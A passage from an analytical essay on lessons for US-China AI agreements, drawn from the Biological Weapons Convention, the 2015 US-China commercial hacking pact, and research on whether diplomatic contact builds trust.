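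From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent was still claiming that a secret programme continued. The White House learned of this in early 1971, and the operation ended that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the operation had not affected Moscow's decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which describes a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, suggests that it may have reinforced what Moscow already believed.

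Because the convention made the work illegal, Moscow classified it even more highly than its nuclear programme, and very few civilian officials knew about it. A Soviet diplomat who said in 1975 that the country had no biological weapons may therefore have been sincere. Western officials would have learned nothing about Biopreparat from years of friendly meetings with such a diplomat.

### Tainted meat

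In April 1979, maintenance staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores drifted over neighbourhoods downwind. At least 68 people died, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

Rumours reached an émigré newspaper in West Germany that October, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). By March 1980 an American intelligence committee saw a "high probability" that the plant still had an active weapons programme. The US State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records a partial dissent by the department's own analysts, who agreed that the accident pointed to stocks of biological weapons but did not think it proved current production.

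Washington proposed confidential talks between the two countries' medical specialists. Moscow kept foreigners out of Sverdlovsk and repeated its claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. It would presumably have made the same claim over a dedicated line for reporting biological accidents.

The story persuaded Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time campaigner against biological weapons. He arranged for Soviet scientists to present their autopsy data in the United States in 1988, called their explanation plausible, and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it. He had some reason to distrust the American agencies. They had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators, including Meselson, found that charge unsubstantiated.

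After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk, examined tissue from the victims and mapped where they had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he wrote with colleagues, concluded that anthrax escaping from the plant had caused the deaths.

Even then, experts disagreed about the amount. Meselson's team estimated a gram or less, which could have come from an accident in legal research on defences. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had earlier estimated as much as 10 kilograms, which would have been clear proof of a violation because the treaty judges a laboratory partly by how much it grows.

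### Defectors and visitors

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal papers that show how Moscow reacted. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed sharing a little information with Washington. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said before, and the foreign ministry backed down. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in May. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

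Soviet officials also misled one another. The day after the protest, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's earlier role unclear, but Smithson writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar expansion of the programme in 1987. Leitenberg thinks Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme when he denied it to Western leaders.

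American and British experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had removed evidence and memorised cover stories, and Smithson reports that Gorbachev had ordered weapons work to resume after the visits. But the experts left the first visit more suspicious than before. On that visit and later ones, they saw chambers for testing explosive devices and far stricter containment than the supposed research needed.

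Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, became president of an independent Russia at the end of 1991. He admitted the Soviet violation to President George H.W. Bush in February 1992 and spoke about it publicly that May. In September, under pressure from Washington and London after more defections, Russia signed a Trilateral Statement with them that promised access to Russian military laboratories. Western teams visited more Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, but never the military ones. The talks ended in 1996, and Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for their failure. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when he wrote in 2014.

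Western funding achieved more than the Trilateral Statement. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work. In return, they gained access to the sites and, Leitenberg writes, assurance that the work there was now legitimate research and business.

UN inspectors had more success in Iraq, where the evidence they found forced the government to admit in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. Smithson uses this to reject the common view that inspections for germ weapons can't work. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and nobody could impose similar terms on a nuclear power.

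### Forms, a protocol and a working group

Members had tried to make the convention more transparent before any of these visits. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year, starting in 1987, about laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms and about unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine factories, defensive research and past weapons programmes. Most members did not submit reports in the early decades, and even in recent years only about half have done so.

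The Soviet Union took part from the start without admitting to a weapons programme. In 1992 Russia declared the old programme but claimed that poor methods and equipment had kept it from achieving anything militarily significant. Russian diplomats also went back to blaming contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk deaths.

Belmar would presumably leave any secret weapons laboratory off the form, so Arden could learn little about Belmar's honesty from the form or from a signature. The form could still be useful later, because if a defector told Arden about a laboratory, Belmar would have to explain why it had never declared it.

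Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of American drug companies and defensive research. That December it tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. The convention, which by then had 144 parties according to SIPRI, still had no inspectors.

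The United States objected partly because a clean report from weak inspections could give governments more false confidence than no report at all. That worry is reasonable, but Washington did not propose a stronger inspection system in place of the draft. The 1991 visits also suggest that experts who know what to look for can learn something even from stage-managed access.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. At its ninth session, in August 2026, the group adopted only a brief procedural report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports formal or informal agreement on 93.5 percent of the draft text. The group is further from verification than this figure suggests, because the paragraphs on that subject set out what future discussions might cover, and agreeing to them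 would not give members the right to enter a laboratory.

The group's mandate runs out at its tenth session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December (United Nations, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

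### Who was deceived?

If the convention created false confidence, it would have made Western governments worry less about Soviet germ weapons after 1972. The declassified record only partly supports this.

American analysts were already underestimating the danger before the treaty. In 1965 they studied photographs of an Aral Sea island that the Soviet Union used for germ tests, but decided not to classify it as a test site, partly because its test grids looked too small. In 1969 the CIA knew of Soviet research but believed that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons and unlikely to use them first. That assessment informed Nixon's decision to end the American programme.

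As Biopreparat grew during the 1970s, American intelligence on the Soviet programme was "meager and often of dubious value", according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas. Davis provides the best evidence that governments dropped precautions, writing that they went to sleep. Experts moved to other jobs or retired, intelligence desks closed and budgets shrank. Even in 1979, after Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous.

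Davis had worked on the subject in British intelligence, so he was well placed to see this happen. But he may also have felt the cuts more keenly than most, and he gives no figures. He blames Nixon's decision, the convention and a fixation on nuclear weapons, and the effects of these are hard to separate. A country that closes its own weapons programme loses many of the people who would recognise someone else's, whether or not it signs a treaty. The convention probably made the neglect easier to justify, but there is little evidence that it was the main cause.

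After Sverdlovsk, the United States did not take the Soviet signature as proof of compliance. Intelligence reports in the 1980s linked at least seven military facilities to the programme. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. Some officials thought such reports went beyond the evidence. Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's arms control staff, said they had never had much credibility because they did so too often. Pasechnik then showed that the reports had understated the programme.

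British and American officials believed that countries with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones, and Smithson writes that Pasechnik's account disproved this. Their mistake came from relying on what they took to be Moscow's interests and had little to do with the Soviet promise. Governments that hope to base AI agreements on shared interests could make the same mistake.

The United States ended its offensive programme more than two years before signing the convention, so it did not give the programme up because it trusted the convention. It also kept its nuclear weapons, the main hedge against a Soviet germ attack. It lost smaller hedges, mainly expertise and attention. Those losses could still have mattered a great deal in a war, because Western armies and hospitals would have faced engineered diseases that their governments did not know existed.

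### What the convention achieved

Without the convention, the Soviet programme would have been legal until someone used the weapons. Because of the treaty, Washington and London could accuse Moscow of breaking a rule, and Yeltsin could admit to a specific violation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group in December 2026 that the convention had helped prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years but provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

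It is hard to know how much the convention prevented. Governments no longer boast of having germ weapons, as the Soviet defence commissar did in 1938, and this may discourage some from building them. Illegality may also have limited the Soviet programme's military value by keeping it secret, since generals can't easily plan to use a weapon they don't know about. Zilinskas points out that biological weapons never come up in a large set of interviews with former Soviet military planners. But the secrecy also made the programme harder for the West to find.

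The right to accuse had little effect by itself. Around 1982, American officials examined the legal issues in formally charging the Soviet Union, but the United States never took the case to the Security Council. After the accident at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union expanded anthrax production at a new site in Kazakhstan. Defectors and the collapse of the Soviet state forced the admission. Governments can also use the right in bad faith. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted the request down.

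### How far AI resembles biology

In both biology and AI, the same equipment and skills serve peaceful and dangerous purposes. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and an AI model that finds software flaws can help a company repair them or a spy agency exploit them. Dangerous work can also be hard to detect from outside. The exterior of the buildings at Stepnogorsk, the Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, did not reveal the weapons factory inside, and a data centre looks the same whatever its computers are doing.

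Insiders are especially valuable for exposing violations in both biological weapons and AI. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat from a few people who had worked there. Smithson notes that Soviet scientists who objected to the work had no safe way to report it. An AI agreement that protected employees who reported violations might reveal more than an exchange of official forms, though such protection would be hard to make credible in an authoritarian country.

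But training the most advanced AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city uses. Satellites can spot the buildings, and chip sales leave records. Outsiders can therefore estimate roughly how much training a country could be doing, which they never could for Biopreparat's work. This evidence helps less once a model exists, because anyone with access can copy it onto a few drives. Foreign experts can also test AI models that companies release to the public, whereas Western laboratories could not get samples from Biopreparat.

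Biological weapons and AI differ most in how much governments want them. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because it thought it could do without them, so it had little temptation to cheat. Neither the United States nor China thinks it can do without advanced AI, so both would be tempted to cheat on an unverified ban.

AI accidents may be easier for outsiders to check than the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak was. The anthrax stayed within the region, where Soviet officials could seize medical records and keep foreigners away. An AI system that escaped onto the internet would probably leave traces on computers in other countries. If Belmar then gave a false explanation, as the Soviets did when they blamed tainted meat, Arden's engineers could check it against what they had found on their own machines.

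## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking. This is the closest precedent for their AI talks, because it involved the same two governments and activity that outsiders can't easily observe. A company that finds hackers in its network has evidence of the break-in, but that evidence seldom shows who ordered it or what happened to the stolen files. Detected Chinese intrusions fell by about 90 percent, but the fall began more than a year before the promise.

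### The working group of 2013

In February 2013 American security researchers traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Barack Obama raised the subject with Xi Jinping at a summit in California that June, and the two governments set up a working group on cybersecurity the same year. Pennington (2014), in *US seeks resumption of cyber talks with China*, reports that Washington saw the group as a diplomatic coup. But Edward Snowden had just begun to reveal the extent of American surveillance, which gave Beijing an easy answer to any complaint.

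The group lasted about a year. On 19 May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five officers of Unit 61398 with stealing secrets from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. China suspended the group the same day, blaming an American "lack of sincerity", according to Xinhua's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US* (2014). Joint work on online money laundering, child pornography and drug trafficking stopped too. "We are in time out," a senior American official said, according to Silicon UK's *US China Cyber Initiative Withers After Hacking Charges*.

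The indictment named officers in public, unlike the complaints that the Soviet and American navies exchanged in private, and Beijing could hardly have ignored it. But a year of private talks had produced no visible change in Chinese hacking, while detected intrusions began to fall around the time of the charges.

### What the two presidents promised

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking. By late summer, newspapers were reporting that his administration had almost finished preparing a package of sanctions against China. The sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit to Washington in September. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate an agreement first.

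The presidents announced the agreement on 25 September. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The word "knowingly" meant a government could blame freelancers. Xi told Obama he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama publicly accepted this, adding that he couldn't guarantee the actions of every American either.

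The condition about intent was even harder to check. If Chinese hackers stole an American company's navigation system design, their government might use it in a missile, which the promise allowed, or give it to a Chinese manufacturer, which it didn't. The company would see the same theft either way. A promise about AI would have the same weakness if it banned a system only when the owner meant to use it for a certain purpose.

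The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that summer, Washington had disclosed the theft of personnel records on about 22 million people, which officials blamed on China. The agreement would not have forbidden that theft. It also did not mention sabotage. The two governments welcomed a recent UN report that recommended states not damage one another's critical infrastructure, but hackers can hide in a power company's network for years without damaging anything.

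The agreement also set up a dialogue on cybercrime between a Chinese minister and the US attorney general and secretary of homeland security. They were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help with investigations. Officials could use a new hotline if a request ran into trouble. The Chinese participants included the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, which was soon doing much of the hacking that American companies complained about.

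### FireEye's count

The best-known evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, which reviewed 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye found that these groups had broken into victims' networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these break-ins, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries and territories.

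Active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The decline began in mid-2014, and the number dropped again shortly before Xi's visit. FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged the second drop to avoid bad publicity. If so, the Chinese government had more control over its hackers than Xi's remark about 1.3 billion people implied.

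Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) presented FireEye's findings as a sign that China was keeping its promise. FireEye was more cautious and called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes".

The figures are only an indirect measure of compliance. FireEye could see mainly its own customers' networks, and it counted attacks on public bodies as well as companies. Its director of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was hard to know whether intruders worked for a state or whether their motives were economic. The monthly figures count active intrusions, so they would also fall if companies got better at removing hackers.

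Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. FireEye described ten cases, whose victims included semiconductor firms and an American healthcare organisation. Some of the hackers stole passwords or packed up files, apparently to take them, but FireEye did not report seeing business files leave any of the networks during this period. The agreement banned theft but not break-ins, so China could say it had kept its word. FireEye may also have caught the hackers early or missed the theft.

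### Four explanations for the decline

The promise, American threats or Xi's reorganisation of the army may have restrained Chinese hackers, or the hackers may just have become harder to catch. These explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | When the count should fall | Where it should fall | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | After September 2015 | In countries that received such a promise | New intrusions by month and country |
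| American charges and threats of sanctions | After May 2014, and again in mid-2015 | Mainly in the United States | The same, with Chinese internal orders |
| Reorganisation of the army | Gradually from 2014 | In many countries, mostly among army hackers | Counts that separate army hackers from others |
| Better concealment | As methods improve, though actual hacking continues | Wherever the new methods are in use | Old intrusions that investigators find years later |

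The 2015 promise and the threat of sanctions both came too late to have caused the decline in 2014, but the timing of the indictments fits well. Many Americans had expected the charges to achieve nothing, since the five officers were unlikely ever to appear in an American court. FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken the charges much more seriously.

Xi was also tightening his control over the army's hackers. In February 2014 he took charge of a new national body for internet security, and he was already cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. That crackdown could have stopped some commercial theft that Beijing had never ordered. At the end of 2015 he brought the army's cyber units under a single new force.

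If the reorganisation were the main cause, intrusions should have fallen in most countries, not only in the United States. FireEye saw a decline across the other 25 places, but it didn't publish separate monthly figures for them, and American cases make up most of the total. Segal and Laskai report that Chinese attacks increased elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia, as they fell in the United States. This suggests that Beijing was responding at least partly to Washington.

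If concealment explained the whole decline, FireEye's chance of spotting an intrusion must have fallen about tenfold in two years, for example from 60% to 6%. That is hard to believe, especially because one group used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. But some hackers certainly became more careful. Another group replaced its tools after a public report exposed them, and Segal and Laskai describe espionage moving from the army's "relatively noisy" hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. That move was also part of the reorganisation, so the two explanations overlap.

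Hackers can also steal from more firms with fewer break-ins, because breaking into one company that manages other firms' computers can open the networks of many customers. A Chinese group called APT10 got into such companies, according to the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018).

China later made similar promises to Britain, in October 2015, and to Australia and Canada, in 2017. If such promises worked, intrusions should have dropped in each country after its own agreement. FireEye's data are too limited to test this, because they end in 2016 and cover only 80 cases across 25 places, or about three each in more than three years. A better test would combine several security companies' records and date each intrusion by when the hackers got in, not by when someone noticed them.

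American pressure and the Chinese army's reorganisation probably explain most of the early decline, though some of the hacking was probably concealed rather than stopped. The promise may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the sanctions threat, because Beijing made the promise to avoid sanctions. The promise was also weak evidence that Beijing intended to stop, since a government that planned to keep stealing would also have wanted a successful state visit.

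### Theft resumes

In May 2017 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, told senators that Chinese hacking continued at volumes "significantly lower" than before the agreement, according to CyberScoop. That November, US prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite navigation equipment maker Trimble. The alleged hacking ran from 2011 to May 2017, so if the charges are accurate, it continued throughout the period in which FireEye's count fell.

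In March 2018 a US government trade investigation concluded that China "continues its policy and practice" of hacking American firms for commercial information, Asia Times reported. That November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had eroded over the past year, according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*. China's foreign ministry said the accusations had no factual basis.

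The timing calls for some caution, because Washington was then using the theft of technology to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. But Joyce also acknowledged in Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, which did not help the case for tariffs. The two claims are compatible, since Chinese hackers could have been breaking into far fewer companies than in 2013 and still have been stealing trade secrets from some of them.

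By 2018, most of the Chinese hacking that US agencies detected in private industry targeted defence contractors, or technology and communications firms whose products supported networks worldwide. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center treated this hacking as part of the threat to American technology, but Beijing could have defended much of it under the agreement as ordinary espionage.

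Segal and Laskai offer two possible explanations for why commercial theft returned. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win credit for a reorganisation it was already planning. Or it may have kept the promise while relations with Washington were worth protecting, then lost interest when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. The second explanation fits the timing of the resurgence Joyce described, but the Boyusec case is evidence for the first. Both could be true, each of different hackers, since FireEye doubted that Beijing directed all 72 groups equally closely.

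### A narrow promise and a broad reading

Even at the time, people described the promise more broadly than its text allowed. At the news conference in September 2015, Obama included the condition about commercial advantage. Xi, speaking through an interpreter, left it out and said that neither government would engage in "online theft of intellectual properties" (The White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Some journalists later went further. Reuters wrote in 2018 that the agreement aimed to stop the hacking of government as well as corporate data, and Asia Times described it as an agreement to curtail state-sponsored cyber espionage.

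Anyone who believed those descriptions would have been surprised by what followed. In a campaign that American investigators call Volt Typhoon, Chinese hackers got into the networks of ports, water utilities and airports, which hold few trade secrets. American officials feared the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these facilities in a conflict over Taiwan. In a separate campaign, Salt Typhoon, hackers got into US telecommunications companies and gained access to officials' calls and text messages, according to SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China*.

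Neither campaign clearly broke the 2015 promise. Salt Typhoon was espionage against a government, which Washington itself considered legitimate, and Volt Typhoon appears to have been preparation for sabotage, which the promise did not cover. China could therefore have fully kept its promise on trade secrets while becoming more dangerous to the United States.

American officials seem to have noticed the change. In ITPro's *China hacking surges against US, claims Trump's former cyber security adviser*, Joyce warned that Chinese hackers were turning to energy, finance, transport and healthcare. In 2018 Coats's testimony still emphasised the lower volume of Chinese hacking since 2015. In 2019 he told Congress of "a growing attack threat" to military systems and critical infrastructure, according to Lawfare's *Intel Chiefs Testify on Global Threats, Cybersecurity and Elections*. The lower volume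 was good news about one kind of hacking but a poor guide to the overall danger, because a few intruders in the right power stations could do more harm than hundreds in company design departments.

### The Geneva meeting of December 2024

Chinese and American officials met privately in Geneva in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the Chinese officials had alluded to the Volt Typhoon intrusions and linked them to American support for Taiwan. China had denied responsibility for years, and the remarks startled the Americans, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*.

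A source described the remarks as indirect and "somewhat ambiguous", according to CPO Magazine. A former US official quoted by Taiwan News said the American delegation had interpreted them as "a tacit admission". The story relies on unnamed American sources, so outsiders can't judge how much the delegation read into them.

If the account is right, the meeting gave American officials Beijing's own explanation of the purpose of the intrusions, which their engineers could not have found on a hacked computer. The engineers already knew that the intruders were there and had good reason to think they were Chinese. The Americans also briefed Donald Trump's incoming team, so the information reached the people who would deal with China next.

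Beijing may have had reasons for sending this message. An intrusion into a water utility can deter the United States from defending Taiwan only if American leaders know about it and think China might use it. The Chinese officials therefore had an interest in being believed, and perhaps in making the hacking sound more deliberate than it was. Washington could check part of the message against its own evidence, but not the part about motive.

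None of the accounts mentions an offer to withdraw the hackers or a promise not to use their access. American engineers could have at least partly confirmed a withdrawal by checking whether the hackers left the networks being monitored. The talks improved Washington's understanding of the threat but, as far as anyone has reported, did not reduce it. That may have been Beijing's purpose in making the remarks.

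### What Washington gave up

The 2013 working group failed as soon as the two governments had a serious quarrel about hacking. The dialogue that replaced it was more durable and met three times before Obama left office. There is no well-known case of its hotline settling a dispute, though the hotline was designed for delayed investigations, not emergencies. *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (emptywheel, 2015) quoted a critic who thought the hotline covered only cybercrime, not national security. The critic also noted that China's military had sometimes failed to answer an older hotline, even during routine tests.

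American companies probably benefited from several years of fewer break-ins, even if the agreement was only a small part of the reason. The lower counts may overstate that benefit.

Few people in the US government seem to have trusted the promise much. On the day he announced it, Obama asked whether words would be "followed by actions". *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reported that he renewed the threat of sanctions in the same appearance. Intelligence agencies kept tracking Chinese hacking and told Congress what they found. The press made most of the overstatements, and there is no sign that companies took down their defences because of them.

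Washington did set aside one precaution: according to The Hill's *NSA official*, the United States reached the agreement "instead of imposing" sanctions. Obama traded the sanctions for a promise without concluding that Chinese hackers were harmless, and he kept the legal power to impose sanctions later. That is a reasonable way to use a threat, but the threat risked becoming less believable each time Washington had evidence of theft and did not act on it. Three years later, in late 2018, Joyce was still saying only that the United States might impose sanctions in response.

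## Personal contact and unofficial talks between experts

The fall in Chinese hacking after 2014 owed little to friendship between American and Chinese officials, but many supporters of AI talks still expect personal contact to help. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, argues that small joint steps "build familiarity between experts" and gradually reduce mistrust, and presidents often make similar claims about their own meetings. If they are right, a meeting could be worthwhile even without an agreement.

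### What experiments on contact have found

Psychologists and economists often study cooperation with a social dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by being selfish but all of them earn less if everyone is. Talking beforehand doesn't change what players can earn, so players who cared only about money would ignore it. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of experiments with one such game, the prisoner's dilemma. The effect of language was the clearest evidence against the assumption of pure self-interest. According to a later summary by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Sally estimated that cooperation rose by more than 45 percentage points when people who would play only once could first talk face to face.

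Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. A typical player who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which favours summits over written exchanges between governments.

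*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports an experiment in which talking raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. About three quarters of that gain came from players judging how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly. Promises and a feeling of closeness accounted for much less. Contact therefore mostly helped cooperative people recognise one another, and did less to make anyone more cooperative. A government that meets with China and correctly recognises it as an uncooperative partner has learned something, but it can't choose a different rival.

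The players in most of these games also spoke only for themselves. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups generally compete more with each other than individuals do. The gap was wider when group members had to decide together and when the two sides' interests conflicted severely, and both conditions apply to rival governments. It was also wider when the players could talk freely, perhaps because talking helps individuals cooperate more than it helps groups.

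*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies of 250,089 people in 38 countries to test whether spending time with members of another group makes people less prejudiced. More contact usually went with less prejudice, but the average correlation was only about −0.21, so contact accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation in prejudice. Tolerant people may be more likely to seek out contact, but Pettigrew and Tropp looked at situations where people had little choice about whom they met and concluded that this did not explain their result.

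A later review, *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck et al., 2019), used stricter criteria and found only 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, but larger studies tended to find smaller effects. None of the 27 tested the effects of interracial contact on people over 25, an age group that includes nearly all diplomats.

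The newest review, Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, covers 61 experiments and more than 30,000 people. The average effect of contact was 0.29 standard deviations, but 0.15 in studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. Effects were also smaller when the participants shared a common goal. Clochard warns that this comparison can't show cause, but the result doesn't support the popular advice that rivals should start with a shared project.

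Prejudice may not be the main problem between governments. An American official can like Chinese colleagues and still expect China's army to hide its AI programmes. Pettigrew and Tropp cite the political scientist H. D. Forbes, who argued that contact can cure individual prejudice but not group conflict. They reply that many psychologists reject this distinction, because people who come to like a few members of a group often come to like the whole group. That reply is fair for neighbours and classmates, but Forbes seems closer to the truth about the United States and China, because their dispute over Taiwan would remain even if nobody in either country disliked the other.

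### Reading a rival leader

When leaders meet, they often want to judge each other's sincerity more than they want to overcome prejudice. The political scientist Marcus Holmes thinks they can judge it fairly well. In William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*, he argues that people in the same room partly simulate each other's thoughts in their own brains, and that the clues they pick up can be quite accurate under certain conditions.

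Experiments on lying are less encouraging. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review found that people told lies from truth about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Suppose Arden's president judges both lies and truths with 54 percent accuracy and starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that Belmar's leader is honest. If the president comes home convinced that the leader is honest, Arden should raise its estimate of that chance to 54 percent, about the same increase as after a signature in the earlier example. Leaders who meet for many hours over several years may do better than strangers in a laboratory, but their counterparts have usually had long careers in which to practise concealment.

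*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how leaders judge an adversary's intentions, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders gave great weight to vivid personal impressions and sometimes ignored costly acts, while American intelligence agencies relied mostly on what they knew of the adversary's weapons.

| | Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev | Neville Chamberlain and Adolf Hitler |
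|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Four summits, 1985 to 1988 | Three meetings in September 1938 |
| The leader's impression | A friend who was sincere about reform | A hard man who would keep his word |
| Who disagreed | The defence secretary and the intelligence agencies | Several ministers and a senior diplomat |
| What the other side had done | Accepted unequal missile cuts and begun to leave Afghanistan | Sent troops into the Rhineland and annexed Austria |
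| What protected the leader from a mistake | A treaty with inspectors | Rearmament at home, but nothing for Czechoslovakia |

Reagan and Chamberlain both felt they had met someone who meant what he said, but Chamberlain was wrong, so that feeling can't explain why Reagan was right. Chamberlain wrote after his first meeting with Hitler that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon". Some of Chamberlain's ministers thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence than this impression.

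Reagan had better evidence, and he was slower to change his mind than the story of his friendship with Gorbachev suggests. Even after two summits, he saw Soviet aims as expansionist until mid-1987. Yarhi-Milo finds that two events in 1988 finally persuaded him and his secretary of state, George Shultz: the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, and Gorbachev's proposal for competitive elections and an independent judiciary.

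The meetings may still have mattered. American intelligence agencies saw the same events and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, met Soviet leaders less often and never changed his mind. Knowing Gorbachev may have made Reagan more willing to believe good evidence when it arrived. But Weinberger had also started out more hostile than Reagan, and the agencies were used to judging intentions by counting weapons. In a magazine interview, Keren Yarhi-Milo called reading intentions from personal meetings "highly biased" (Debenedetti, 2016), although Reagan, who did this, saw the change before his analysts did.

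Reagan also had less to lose than Chamberlain if he was wrong about the other leader. His 1987 treaty with Gorbachev on medium-range missiles let American inspectors visit Soviet bases. Chamberlain agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, where Czechoslovakia had its border fortifications, and Czechoslovakia could not get them back when Hitler seized Prague the following March. Chamberlain had reasons besides his faith in Hitler. His military advisers thought Britain was unready for war, and Britain kept rearming after the agreement. But his impression of Hitler helped him defend the policy to doubtful ministers.

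In July 1937 the British ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, proposed a test. He wrote that he would doubt that Germany had aggressive intentions against Britain unless it abandoned the naval agreement between the two countries. Hitler kept that agreement until April 1939, six weeks after he had taken Prague. Henderson's test covered only Germany's intentions towards Britain, so it gave no warning of the occupation of Prague.

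Some meetings create no warmth between the participants. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) suggests that leaders bond only if they meet in person, exclude outsiders, focus on the same thing and share a mood. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev understood each other's positions better after their 1961 Vienna summit, but Kennedy said that Khrushchev had "just beat the hell out of me". Holmes and Wheeler see strong evidence that Khrushchev's success in Vienna encouraged him to send missiles to Cuba the next year.

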